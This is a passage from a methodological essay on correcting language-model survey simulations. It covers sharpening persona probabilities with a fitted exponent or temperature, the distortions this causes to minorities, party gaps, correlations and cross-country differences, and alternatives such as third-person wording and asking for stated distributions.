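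One workaround is to give every option a little probability in advance. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė mixed each forecast with 1 percent of an even distribution, because their scoring rule doesn't work with probabilities of zero. With an exponent below 1, however, the result depends heavily on the amount mixed in, which is the researcher's arbitrary choice. Suppose ten draws give six answers of "only some", four of "a great deal" and none of "hardly any". With α = 1/2, "hardly any" gets 4 percent if the researcher mixes in 1 percent, and 8 percent if the researcher mixes in 5 percent.

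Setting the temperature in the request is better if the provider allows it. For single-token answers, T = 1/α applies the exponent before the draw, so rare options can still be drawn with whatever probability they have after sharpening. But Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had to run the GPT-5 and GPT-6 families at the provider's default temperature. Bang and colleagues couldn't sharpen GPT-6.1 Sol either. Its personas already repeated their answers at least as reliably as real people, so their consistency didn't need correcting.

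### Sharpening each persona or the pooled population

A researcher can apply the exponent to each persona's distribution and then average, or average first and apply the exponent to the topline. The two orders can move the topline in opposite directions. Suppose half the personas support a policy with probability 0.90 and the other half with probability 0.30, so the topline is 60 percent. Squaring the topline distribution raises support to 69 percent. Squaring each persona's distribution turns 0.90 into 0.99 and 0.30 into 0.16, and the topline falls to 57 percent.

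An exponent fitted at one level therefore can't be used at the other. If 69 percent of real people supported the policy, a pooled exponent of 2 would reproduce that figure. But when the exponent is applied to these personas, their average support never rises above about 60 percent, whatever the value of α.

Whether to sharpen each persona's probabilities or the pooled ones should depend on where the error arose. If training flattened each persona's answers, the correction should be applied to each persona. Pooled sharpening transforms only the topline and ignores how the personas produced it. The first section described two simulated publics in which 30 percent chose "a great deal". In one, 30 personas were nearly certain of that answer, and in the other, everyone gave it with probability 0.30. If the question is treated as that answer against all others, a pooled exponent of 2 cuts both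 toplines to 16 percent, although nobody in the first public was undecided. Pooled sharpening also leaves the researcher without corrected individual answers to break down by age or party.

Persona-level sharpening can make simulated people consistent, which pooled sharpening cannot do. Bang and colleagues chose their exponent of about 6.7 partly by test-retest reliability, meaning how closely the same respondents' answers agree when a question is asked twice. With the Qwen model, their personas reached 54 percent of human reliability without sharpening and 95 percent with it. Real respondents moved to the other side of the scale's midpoint in 8.1 percent of cases over ten days, and the sharpened personas did so in 7.4 percent. Sharpening each persona also moves the topline, so Bang and colleagues then adjusted the toplines to human data.

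### Fitting the exponent and testing it

Fitting α requires a set of questions that real people have answered. The researcher chooses a measure of distance between the simulated and human distributions, sets some questions aside, and finds the α that gives the smallest average distance on the rest. The search should include values below 1, since otherwise the only possible results are sharpening or no change. The researcher then applies that α to the questions set aside and checks whether the average distance is smaller than with α = 1, which leaves the simulated distributions unchanged.

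Whether sharpening seems warranted can depend on the choice of distance. In the previous section's second worked case, the true shares were 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30 percent, but the model gave the strong answers only a third of their weight. Matching the entropy gives an exponent of 2, but that exponent raises the Wasserstein distance from 0.33 to 0.37. Among exponents of zero or more, the distance is lowest, at 0.30, when the exponent is zero, which discards the model's answers and gives every option 20 percent. Neither criterion leads to the reweighting that restores the true shares.

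Jo tested fitted temperatures on the small Llama model, using 1,506 opinion questions from Pew surveys, without personas, and fitting on 70 percent of them. The average Wasserstein distance from the American public's answers was 0.22 before any correction and 0.17 with one temperature for all questions. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question reduced it to 0.11. This is not a usable method because it requires knowing the human answers to every question, but it shows the lowest average error that temperature scaling could reach here. That error is still well above zero because temperature cannot change how the options rank by probability. The improvement also doesn't show that sharpening in particular helps, since a fitted temperature may flatten the probabilities.

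The choice of which questions to set aside also matters. Abels and colleagues fitted the temperature for each question on all their other questions, which keeps a question's own answers out of its correction. But eight of their 35 questions ask about confidence in institutions such as the government, parliament and the courts, so when one of these is set aside, seven closely related questions remain in the fit. Setting aside whole topics is a harder test and more like applying the correction to a new questionnaire. Jo did this for fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself on human answers, and found that training on one topic nearly always improved results on the others, but by very different amounts. A similar test of a fitted exponent would be easy to run.

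If no questions are held out for testing, the result is only a best case. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* acknowledges this limit, since the researchers fitted and tested their temperatures on the same exam questions. Even with that advantage, most models did no better than a crude baseline that gave the correct answer the same raised probability on every question and divided the rest equally among the wrong ones. The models identified the right answers but did not predict which wrong answers pupils find tempting, and changing the temperature could not correct that.

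Bang and colleagues ran a stricter test. They chose their exponent on half of one survey, then kept it for two other surveys and a second model. With Qwen, the exponent transferred well to the new surveys, where reliability was 90 and 106 percent of the human level. It transferred much less well to Gemma, whose reliability was 116 to 124 percent of the human level on the three surveys. On the survey with the ten-day retest, Gemma's personas switched sides in 0.4 percent of cases, about a twentieth of the human rate.

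*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) argues that a temperature fitted on one dataset tends to suit only that dataset. It suggests that a single temperature may be too simple for varied data, and that the fit may reflect quirks of the validation questions.

### Three questions with different exponents

Questions with two options show why one exponent struggles with a whole survey. If the model gives an option probability *p* and the human share is *h*, the exponent that makes them match is

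α = log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) / log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

The table applies this to three invented questions. The last two columns give the model's corrected answer if the researcher uses the same exponent for all three.

| Question | Model | Humans | Matching exponent | With α = 2 | With α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 69% | 1.97 | 69% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 60% | 0.48 | 84% | 60% |
| C | 60% | 45% | −0.49 | 69% | 55% |
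| Average error, in points | 11.3 | – | – | 16.3 | 8.0 |

Question A needs sharpening, with an exponent of about 2, and question B needs flattening, with an exponent of about 0.5. Neither adjustment can match the human share of 45 percent on question C, because flattening can lower the model's probability only to 50 percent. Matching it would require a negative exponent, which would reverse the order of the options. That would be a bad choice because the same exponent would turn a probability of 90 percent on another question into 25 percent.

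A single exponent of 0.48 gives the lowest average error across the three questions. It corrects question B and reduces the error on question C, but it increases the error on question A from 9 to 14 points. An exponent of 2 corrects question A but makes the survey as a whole less accurate than it would be with no correction.

A more flexible formula would not remove the conflict. The model gives 60 percent on both A and C, so any correction that uses only the model's probabilities must give both questions the same result, while the human shares are 24 points apart. The researcher would need other information to distinguish the questions, such as their topics. Fitting a separate exponent for each question would require the human answers that the simulation is meant to predict.

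Averaging the exponents of individual questions is also an unreliable way to choose an overall value. If the model gives an option 51 percent, matching a human share of 55 percent requires an exponent of 5, and matching 45 percent requires −5. A survey of 400 people has a margin of error of about 5 points, so chance alone could produce either value when the true share is 50 percent. Minimizing the distance over all questions avoids this problem, because changing α hardly moves an answer close to 50 percent.

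### What studies of temperature have found

Several studies have varied the temperature of simulated respondents, and most offer little support for sharpening. Abels and colleagues found that lowering the temperature increased the error in countries' average answers under every prompting method they tested. A temperature of 0.3, which an earlier study had used, did worse than the default of 1. The larger models in the exam study also needed higher temperatures to resemble pupils.

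*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports a similar pattern for experiments in operations management, the study of business decisions such as how much stock to order. The model's answers clustered on a few options, while people's were widely spread. Raising the temperature narrowed this gap, and in one experiment it also made the conclusions agree with the original ones.

Higher temperatures do not always help. Lee and Wang measured how well simulated answers reproduced the correlations between different personality questionnaires. In all three models they tested, raising the temperature above the default increased the error. Llama 3.1's error rose from 0.254 to 0.363. They did not test temperatures below the default. More random answers can improve the spread of answers to one question while weakening the correlations between questions, so the best temperature depends on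 what the researcher wants to reproduce.

In an early study, *Understanding The Effect Of Temperature On Alignment With Human Opinions*, Pavlovic and Poesio (2024) found that raising the temperature had mixed effects. They asked GPT-3.5 whether texts were abusive or offensive, drew ten answers per text at temperatures near 0, at 0.8 and at 2, and compared the answers with the split among human annotators. In one dataset, where the annotators were unanimous on 42 percent of texts, raising the temperature from near 0 to 2 reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the human split from 0.51 to 0.44. In another, where they were unanimous on 86 percent, the same change increased the distance from 0.15 to 0.20. In the third dataset, the best temperature depended on the measure of distance.

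Pavlovic and Poesio also read the model's log probabilities, and those estimates hardly changed with temperature, probably because the interface returned the probabilities before applying the temperature. A researcher should check whether the model in use does the same, to avoid applying an exponent twice or not at all.

None of these experiments tested whether sharpening restores opinions that safety training has muted, but they suggest that a fitted exponent is about as likely to be below 1 as above it.

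### When the model changes

A fitted exponent is specific to one version of a model. Developers often replace models, and an update can change how concentrated the answers are or which answer is most probable. The old exponent would then correct for an error that no longer exists.

Newer versions of a model are not reliably better at simulating people. Lee and Wang compared three releases of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 14 pairs of questionnaires. The two older releases got the direction of the correlation right for 13 pairs, and the newest for only 10. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė compared successive releases in ten product lines. In five lines, the newest release matched the human data statistically significantly worse than an earlier one, and in none was it significantly better. Neither study refitted an exponent for each release, but given their results, it is risky to assume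 that an exponent chosen for an older release still works for a newer one.

A researcher can reduce the risk by requesting a specific version by name instead of the latest one, and by keeping a set of questions with human answers to rerun after each change. If the old exponent no longer beats α = 1 on those questions, the researcher needs to refit or drop it.

### Whether the data could support a better correction

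One objection to fitting an exponent is that the same human data could be used for a more powerful method. Jo's results support this objection. Fine-tuning on the training questions reduced the average distance on unseen questions to 0.13, compared with 0.17 for the single temperature. The fine-tuned model did worse on most of the general-knowledge topics Jo examined, but that hardly matters for a model used only to simulate surveys.

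If the human data already cover the questions being studied, the simulation may add nothing. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested how well each decision model's probabilities predicted the answers of the 100 real employees. Every model did worse than a forecast that ignored the individual and used the share of 163 other employees who chose each answer.

Sharpening with an exponent requires less data and less access to the model than fine-tuning. Jo's fine-tuning used about 1,050 questions and required the model's weights, which developers of closed models do not release. An exponent is one number, so a researcher can estimate it from far fewer questions and apply it to any model that reports probabilities. It is therefore a reasonable candidate when human data are scarce and the questions of interest are new.

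A researcher could instead correct the probabilities with a weight that restores strong answers after a fixed penalty. Like the exponent, this weight is a single number that can be fitted to the same questions. Testing both corrections on the same unseen topics would show which one better fits the model's errors.

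## What sharpening distorts

Sharpening can lower the average error on a set of test questions and still distort features of the data that the test did not measure, such as the size of a minority or the gap between two parties. The examples below use an exponent of α = 2 on each persona's probabilities unless stated otherwise. Human data can reveal all of these distortions, but each requires a different comparison.

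### Minorities vanish

Suppose that every persona in a group supports a policy with probability 0.90. Sharpening raises support to 98.8 percent, so the number of opponents among 1,000 simulated people falls from about 100 to about 12. Smaller minorities lose a larger share of their members. A minority of 40 percent falls to 31 percent, losing less than a quarter of its members, while a minority of 2 percent loses about 98 percent of its members.

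Simulated shoppers show the same effect. In *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025), a model chose between diaper brands in 1,000 runs, and temperatures below 1 over-represented Pampers, the leading brand.

Sharpening can change which side has the majority because it makes each persona's less likely answer rarer. If 45 percent of personas support a policy with probability 0.95 and the other 55 percent support it with probability 0.15, overall support is 51 percent. Squaring the answer probabilities and renormalizing them changes the two support probabilities to 0.997 and 0.03, and overall support falls to 47 percent. The second group's occasional answers in favor contributed about eight of the original 51 points, and sharpening removes most of them.

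Researchers who look only at the most popular answer can miss that a minority has shrunk, because a rise from 90 to 99 percent looks modest. The loss is clearer when they compare the shares of real and simulated respondents who chose the least popular answers. If 10 percent of real respondents chose an option but only 1 percent of simulated ones did, the simulated group is too small to break down by age or region.

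### Gaps between groups widen

In an example with two parties of equal size, 70 percent of one party and 30 percent of the other support a policy. Sharpening changes those figures to 84 and 16 percent, which widens the gap from 40 to 69 points. The topline stays at 50 percent, so checking it would not reveal the change. Party now explains 48 percent of the variance in answers, up from 16 percent.

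Sharpening can also shrink the gap between groups. Groups with 90 and 70 percent support move to 99 and 84 percent, which reduces the difference from 20 points to about 14. In general, groups on opposite sides of 50 percent move apart, while groups that both lean strongly the same way can move closer together. Sharpening therefore exaggerates party conflict on divisive issues and can hide real differences of degree on popular ones.

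Many simulations already exaggerate group differences, as Pew found with its digital twins. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) tested two Claude and two Llama models on 10 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of US adults, and 16 from the World Values Survey. Political leaning explained about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans and up to 67 percent among simulated ones. The larger models exaggerated group differences at least as much as the smallest.

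Chen and colleagues also calculated how this would affect a team choosing which group to target. The models inflated gaps between groups two to four times, and a team relying on them would have chosen the wrong group in 50 to 72 percent of cases. In up to 41 percent of cases on the cross-cultural questions, the models produced a split that did not exist among real people. Sharpening such answers is likely to widen gaps that are already too wide. A researcher can detect the problem only by comparing the simulated answers with real answers from the same groups.

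### The result depends on how the questionnaire divides its options

Suppose a persona has a 25 percent chance of strongly agreeing, a 25 percent chance of somewhat agreeing and a 50 percent chance of disagreeing, so agreement and disagreement are equally likely. Sharpening by squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives 17, 17 and 67 percent, which lowers total agreement from 50 to 33 percent. If the researcher merges the two "agree" options first, sharpening does not change the 50-50 split.

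If a questionnaire splits the agreeing half evenly into *n* options and keeps one option for disagreement, agreement after squaring is 1/(*n* + 1). It is 50 percent with one agreeing option, 33 percent with two and 25 percent with three, even though the opinion is the same. Splitting both sides equally avoids this particular error, since four options with 25 percent each stay equal. However, many surveys mix formats. The General Social Survey questions that Bang and colleagues used have between two and seven options, so the same exponent affects different questions differently.

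Merging the options before sharpening makes sense if the model split its probability too evenly between agreeing and not agreeing, while sharpening the original options first makes sense if it spread its probability too evenly over each of them. A researcher can try both orders. If total agreement differs between them by more than the survey's margin of error, the conclusion depends on how the questionnaire divides answers into options.

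### Existing biases grow

Suppose that 60 percent of real people report having voted in a local election, and that a model biased towards the respectable answer puts the figure at 70 percent for every persona. Squaring and renormalizing the probabilities raises the model's figure to 84 percent, so the error grows from 10 points to 24. If the real figure were 80 percent, the same operation would reduce the error from 10 points to 4. Sharpening amplifies biases as well as opinions, and it also amplifies the effect of a training penalty on strong answers.

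Some models tend to agree with whatever statement they receive. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė measured this in their Lithuanian workplace survey, where 13 of the 68 statements are worded in the opposite direction from the others. GPT-6 Luna agreed more than real employees by 0.53 human standard deviations when it wrote its answers, and by 1.48 when it returned probabilities as a decision model.

Pairs of opposite statements can reveal this bias without human data. Suppose a persona agrees with "this change will help us" with probability 0.70 and with "this change will harm us" with probability 0.55. For people who hold a consistent view and must either agree or disagree, the two probabilities should add up to about 1. Here they add up to 1.25. Sharpening raises them to 0.84 and 0.60, which add up to 1.44, so the persona contradicts itself more often.

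### Opinions line up too neatly

Sharpening also changes the correlations between answers to different questions. In the two-party example, suppose the researcher asks a second question, about an unrelated topic, and the parties again split 70 to 30. A simulated person's answer to one question is a clue to the person's party, and so to the other answer. The correlation between the two answers is 0.16 before sharpening and 0.48 afterwards. It rises only because each answer is now a better clue to the person's party.

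Even before sharpening, simulated opinions are much more orderly than real ones. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. Among other things, they measured the share of variance explained by the first principal component, the single combination of answers that captures the most variation between people. In politics, this might resemble a left-right score. The higher the share, the better one number sums up a person's opinions.

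The simulated publics were substantially more orderly than the real one, both on this measure and on a second that captures how much the answers depend on each other overall. Holding demographic traits constant reduced the orderliness far more for the models than for people, so demographics accounted for more of it in the models. The models also exaggerated the main dimension of opinion and lacked the weaker patterns found among real Americans.

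In the two-party example, if all 52 questions split 70 to 30, sharpening with an exponent raises the share of variance that the first component explains from 18 percent to 49 percent.

Models' answers to other surveys also show this excess order. Suchecki and Florès estimated that real Europeans' answers to their 15 questions had nearly ten independent dimensions, while the two models' answers had about five. In the Lithuanian survey, the average correlation between questions was 0.22 for people and 0.36 for the median of 47 models that write their answers.

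Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's work on decision models shows how a researcher could mistake the excess for an improvement. They turned the same probabilities into answers in two ways, by drawing from them at random and by taking the most probable option, which is the limit of sharpening. For all 14 models, taking the most probable option matched the human answer shares less closely but matched the pattern of correlations better. For Jev 1.13, the match on answer shares fell from 0.91 to 0.78 and the match on correlations rose from 0.35 to 0.67.

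Part of that gain is real, because drawing each answer separately adds noise that hides links between questions. But the correlation score compares only the pattern of correlations, so it is unaffected by a uniform rise in all of them. That is the error we should expect from sharpening personas that differ mainly by party. A researcher should therefore also compare the average correlation between unrelated questions with the average in human responses.

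### Sharpening in the latent-predisposition study

Bang and colleagues sharpened their personas deliberately and measured many of these side effects. They used three US surveys:

- 622 online respondents answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most of them answered again ten days later.
- 856 respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey answered 12 questions on topics such as redistribution, crime, abortion and trust in institutions.
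- 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas, and most took part in a follow-up.

The first personas tested were ordinary ones, which stated a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Two open models, Qwen 3.8 27B and Gemma 4 26B, answered all three surveys, and GPT-6.1 Sol answered the first. In the simulated answers, opinions on unrelated topics were 1.6 to 4.6 times as correlated as among real people. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times as wide, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Within each party, the standard deviation of answers was 41 to 91 percent of the human one. GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on all four measures.

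An obvious way to weaken the correlations in such a public is to make its answers more random. Bang and colleagues tried this in several ways, including a higher temperature, invented life stories and an instruction to avoid party stereotypes. The correlations fell, but mostly because each persona became less consistent. On the survey with the ten-day retest, Qwen's personas switched sides between two runs in 15 to 18 percent of cases, about twice the human rate. A pollster following this public over time would report changes of opinion that never happened. This inconsistency is why Bang and colleagues sharpen the probabilities.

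Bang and colleagues first gave each persona its own stable traits, which they call latent predispositions: a level of political engagement, the importance of six values such as tradition and security, and a position on each topic relative to the persona's party. One example is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics and is somewhat more conservative on climate, but noticeably more liberal on bank regulation, than people with similar politics. Less engaged personas depart from their party more often, which matches the political science finding that people with consistent ideologies are mostly politically engaged. The traits come from fixed probabilities, not from the real respondent's survey answers.

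**The correction.** They then sharpened each persona's answers with their exponent of about 6.7 (τ = 0.15 in their notation). Finally, they calibrated the answers to human totals, either for the whole public or within each party. Calibration moves probability between neighboring options until the simulated shares match the human ones, and it keeps the personas in the same order along the scale.

The table gives the results for Qwen on the survey with the ten-day retest, after calibration within each party. Reliability (test-retest) and the correlation between unrelated topics are shown as ratios to the human values, so 1 is ideal. The correlation error combines the differences between simulated and human correlations over all 91 pairs of questions. Even a second sample of real people has an error of 1.10, because of chance.

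| Personas | Exponent | Reliability | Correlation between unrelated topics | Correlation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.52 | 1.21 | 1.65 |
| Ordinary | 6.7 | 0.86 | 1.63 | 2.46 |
| Ordinary | 20 | 0.94 | 1.66 | 2.54 |
| With stable individual traits | 1 | 0.54 | 0.83 | 1.50 |
| With stable individual traits | 6.7 | 0.95 | 1.10 | 1.68 |
| Second sample of real people | – | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.10 |

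Sharpening made the ordinary personas nearly as consistent as people, but it also made the personas in each party all give that party's typical answers, and the correlation error rose by more than half. When the personas had stable traits, a smaller exponent was enough to reach human consistency. The error then rose only from 1.50 to 1.68, and sharpening no longer destroyed the variety within each party.

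### Why individual differences change the result

The two-party example can explain both outcomes. Suppose again that the parties split 70 to 30 on two unrelated questions. In one simulated public, every member gives their party's usual answer with probability 0.70. In the other, three quarters of each party's members give the usual answer with probability 0.90 and the remaining quarter with probability 0.10. That quarter is chosen at random separately for each question. Before sharpening, both publics have the same topline and the same party gap.

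| Public | Exponent | Party gap, in points | Reliability | Correlation between the two questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of a party are alike | 1 | 40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Members of a party are alike | 2 | 69 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Members of a party are alike | 5.2 | 98 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Members differ by question | 1 | 40 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Members differ by question | 2 | 49 | 0.95 | 0.24 |

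Reliability here is the plain correlation between two answers from the same persona to the same question. When members of a party are alike, only their party stays the same from one answer to the next, so reliability equals the correlation between the two questions whatever the sharpening exponent. When members have their own stable positions, sharpening makes each persona more likely to give its own position, even if it dissents from the party. Answers to each question then become highly consistent, while answers to the two questions remain only weakly correlated.

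Calibration cannot supply the missing differences between personas. If sharpening makes all the personas in a party certain of one answer and the real party splits 60 to 40, calibration has to pick at random which 40 percent give the other answer, and the personas become inconsistent again. Bang and colleagues ran into this limit in 16 of 36 combinations of ordinary persona type, model and survey, where no exponent up to 100 brought the calibrated answers to 90 percent of human reliability.

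Matching the overall human totals also left the party gap too wide. On the federal spending survey, the gap between Qwen's ordinary Democrats and Republicans was 1.52 times the human gap after calibration to those totals. With an exponent of 20, it was 1.83 times the human gap, although the totals still matched. Calibrating within each party corrects the party gap directly, but it requires human totals for each party and may leave other gaps, such as those by age or religion, distorted.

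**Reactions to messages.** The spending survey came with an experiment in which people read news about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus. Sharpening tends to exaggerate the effects of such articles on undecided personas. If an article raises support from 50 to 55 percent, squaring the probabilities turns this into a rise from 50 to 60 percent. Real people's opinions on the topic of the article moved by 0.10 standard deviations on average. Qwen's ordinary personas moved by 0.69 after calibration, and by 0.73 after calibration and sharpening with an exponent of 6.7. Sharpening raised the typical error over all 20 combinations of article and question more, from 0.48 to 0.70, so much of the extra error probably came from questions that the article was not about. For the personas with stable traits, the error grew only from 0.26 to 0.28. A campaign that tests messages on sharpened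 ordinary personas would greatly overestimate how persuasive they are.

### How far the study's result extends

The case for individual traits is fairly strong. In a control test with Qwen, Bang and colleagues replaced the traits with hobbies and daily routines in the same format, and the correlation error rose to 2.10, so the longer prompt did not cause the improvement. When they compared all persona types at 90 percent of human reliability, their trait-based personas had the lowest error in all six combinations of open model and survey, although the margin was small for Gemma on federal spending. However, they tried 32 versions of their own personas and far fewer of the alternatives, which gave theirs an advantage.

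The traits help only on topics that the persona mentions. When Bang and colleagues left veterans' care and taxes out of the personas, the correlations between these topics and the others were as inflated as with ordinary personas. GPT-6.1 Sol also applied each stated deviation too uniformly across the questions within a topic. For that model, after calibration within each party, a simple instruction saying that real people often hold mixed views worked better than the traits.

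Not every model gives inconsistent answers, which weakens the case for sharpening. Qwen's answers were inconsistent, but Gemma's ordinary personas already had 98 percent of human reliability on the survey with the ten-day retest. Suchecki and Florès also found little variation between runs of the same persona. In the Lithuanian survey, 31 models answered repeatedly as the same employees, and their ranges of answers were too narrow to forecast those employees well. Researchers should therefore measure a persona's consistency before deciding that it needs an exponent.

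### Differences between countries

Simulated differences between countries can be too large or too small depending on how the researcher writes the personas. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, simulated 300 respondents per country with four open models. They used six questions from the World Values Survey in six countries and a 50-question personality test in three countries. For each question, they measured how far each country's answer distribution lay from the average of all the countries. They then divided the overall result by the same figure for human respondents, so a score of 100 percent means simulated countries differ as much as real ones.

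Personas that stated only the country scored between 184 and 501 percent, exaggerating national differences. Detailed personas that combined demographic, personality, social and lifestyle traits scored between 14 and 59 percent, making the countries too similar. A third method, which expanded one-line descriptions into profiles, scored between 44 and 99 percent. The detailed personas may have scored low because Chae and colleagues drew their traits from the same list for every country, so these scores are weak evidence that detail itself removes cultural differences.

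Applying an exponent to country totals of 70 and 30 percent would more than triple the divergence on this measure. That would worsen the caricature from country-only personas. It might bring the flattened countries closer to a score of 100 percent, but the score measures only how much countries differ, not which country holds which view. If a model swaps two countries' views, sharpening moves both further from the truth, even though the score may improve.

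The usual measures of accuracy are poor at detecting either problem. The detailed personas flattened country differences most in all eight combinations of model and questionnaire, yet by a standard distance measure they came closest to the human answers in six of them. Chae and colleagues also tested real survey data by moving every country's answers to the values questions 20 percent of the way towards the average. This removed 38 percent of the divergence between countries, but the altered data differed from the original by only 0.5 percent of a typical model's error. A researcher who chooses an exponent by average distance could therefore change national differences greatly without noticing.

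### When sharpening does little harm

Sharpening changes little when the personas are already nearly certain. Squaring turns a probability of 98 percent into 99.96 percent. With Gemma's ordinary personas, the correlation error was already large, and an exponent of 6.7 raised it only from 2.64 to 2.71. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) similarly reports that the average and the spread of simulated answers hardly changed across three temperatures. Sharpening also does little good in such cases, which a researcher can easily identify by checking how much probability each persona gives to its leading answer.

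A small exponent is also fairly safe. With α = 1.1, a 90 percent majority becomes 92 percent, and the gap between parties at 70 and 30 percent grows from 40 to 43 points.

Sharpening can improve the data if the personas already hold the right mix of positions but express them with too much uncertainty. Suppose 70 percent of real people support a policy. If 70 percent of the personas support it with probability 0.90 and the rest with probability 0.10, simulated support is 66 percent. Squaring each persona's probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises support to 69.5 percent. The minority remains because it consists of personas who oppose the policy.

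Simulating a public requires the right mix of positions, but each persona need not match a particular person. In the European study, the correlation between simulated answers and those of the real people behind the personas was only 0.28 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini. If a researcher used sharpening to predict individuals, it would mostly make wrong answers more certain.

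## Other ways to recover strong opinions

If a model gives a moderate answer a higher probability than a strong one, sharpening cannot reverse that order. Other methods sometimes can, by changing the question or the form of the answer, or by using answers from real people. Base models are another option, though their answers can also be milder than people's.

### Rewording the question

Survey researchers ask about sensitive topics indirectly so that people feel less pressure to give the respectable answer. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) tested whether similar rewording works on language models. Two Llama 3.1 models and GPT-4.1-mini answered ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies as 5,441 personas with randomly combined traits, such as race, party and church attendance.

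Nine of the questions have a socially desirable end, such as more government spending to help people pay for health insurance. With the original wording, all three models leaned further towards that end than people did. The average gap was between 0.12 and 0.22 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a shift in the sense used earlier, not a pull to the middle. Chapala and colleagues suspect that training against harmful stereotypes causes much of it, but they didn't test any base models.

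The table shows how each change affected the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the human answers. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap, so negative values in the table are improvements.

| Prompt | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (divergence) | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.078 |
| Third person ("How would this respondent...") | −0.039 | +0.028 | −0.017 |
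| Third person, plus more neutral wording on some questions | −0.026 | +0.005 | −0.019 |
| Statement reversed (six questions only) | +0.026 | +0.121 | +0.146 |
| Instruction to value logic and objectivity | +0.009 | +0.015 | +0.042 |
| Request for honesty and a promise not to judge | −0.003 | +0.007 | +0.043 |

Using the third person alone worked best. For the small Llama model, it reliably reduced both the divergence and the desirability gap across questions. For GPT-4.1-mini, only the reduction in the gap was reliable. The large Llama model got slightly worse on both measures.

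Reversing the statement had the worst average result, partly because it is hard to do without changing the meaning. For example, one question was about families in which the man works and the woman stays at home, and the reversed version was about couples who share both roles. Promising not to judge also made GPT-4.1-mini's results worse, raising its divergence by more than half. Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity may draw attention to the possibility of being evaluated, but they did not test this.

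Even the successful wording, a neutral third-person version, did not always help. On racial diversity, it cut GPT-4.1-mini's desirability gap from 0.43 to 0.27 and brought the whole distribution closer to the human one. On income inequality, it narrowed the gap but moved the distribution further from the human one. When Chapala and colleagues tried it on ten World Values Survey questions in the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, only two questions improved on both measures in all three countries. On every question with a desirable answer, that answer was also the more left-wing one, so the study cannot fully separate social desirability bias from a political leaning.

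### When better individual answers make a worse public

The vaccine study, *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, instead found evidence against using the third person. With one formal wording, switching from "you" to the third person moved the simulated distribution further from the human one in three of six combinations of model and question, and had no detectable effect on agreement with individual respondents. Advice to use the third person therefore may not hold for a new model or topic.

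The study's main experiment used the answers of 340 real people to compare six prompts, which put the person's party first, in the middle or last, and were written either casually or like a formal survey record. The researchers measured individual agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large misses more than small ones. On confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety, a formal prompt with party first raised kappa by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.07 for Gemini 3 Flash, although the last gain was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

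But the formal style on its own had a mixed effect on Claude. Averaged over the three party positions, it raised kappa by 0.046 and also increased the Wasserstein distance from the human distribution by 0.036. This is possible because of how kappa works:

κ = 1 − E / (*v* + *u* + *d*²),

where E is the average squared error, *v* and *u* are the variances of the real and simulated answers, and *d* is the difference between their means. Suppose the means are equal, the real variance is 0.6, the simulated variance is 0.2 and E is 0.60. Kappa is then 1 − 0.60/0.80 = 0.25. If a new prompt raises the simulated variance to 0.4 and E to 0.65, kappa rises to 0.35 although the errors have grown. In the vaccine study, kappa rose in 23 of 24 comparisons, and in eight of those 23 the squared error rose too.

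Listing the person's traits as labeled fields instead of sentences was the most dependable change. It brought the simulated distribution closer to the human one in all six combinations of model and question.

A researcher could also tell the model to give stronger answers, but the same study shows that this would help on some questions and do harm on others. All three models were too mild on federal oversight, but they gave too many definite answers on whether vaccines are safe. On the vaccine question, 34 percent of Claude's simulated respondents disagreed or strongly disagreed, compared with 4 percent of real people, and its answers had 1.64 times the human variance. No model chose "neither agree nor disagree", a common answer among real people, more than 5 percent of the time, possibly because people use this option to say they have no opinion, whereas a model infers an opinion from the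 persona.

Maier and colleagues found a similar trade-off with simulated shoppers, who nearly always rated their interest in a product as 3 out of 5. Encouraging the models to use the top of the scale made the distribution of ratings slightly more realistic, but it made the models worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones.

### Asking for a distribution instead of an answer

A model that must pick one option tends to pick the most likely one every time. Asking the model what percentage of a group would choose each option avoids this. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, compared the two approaches on 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study. They divided Americans into 20 groups by ideology, gender and race. For each group and question, GPT-4o-mini either answered 20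 times as a single member or stated the whole group's distribution of answers once.

In 77 percent of the 1,680 cases, the stated distribution was closer to the human one than the repeated single answers were, and in 73 percent its mean was closer. The largest difference was in the spread. The standard deviation of the single answers was on average 0.423 below the human figure, often because all 20 answers were the same, while that of the stated distributions was 0.042 above it. Asking for percentages therefore made the answers slightly too spread out instead of far too concentrated. Where people nearly all agreed, the repeated single answers sometimes did better.

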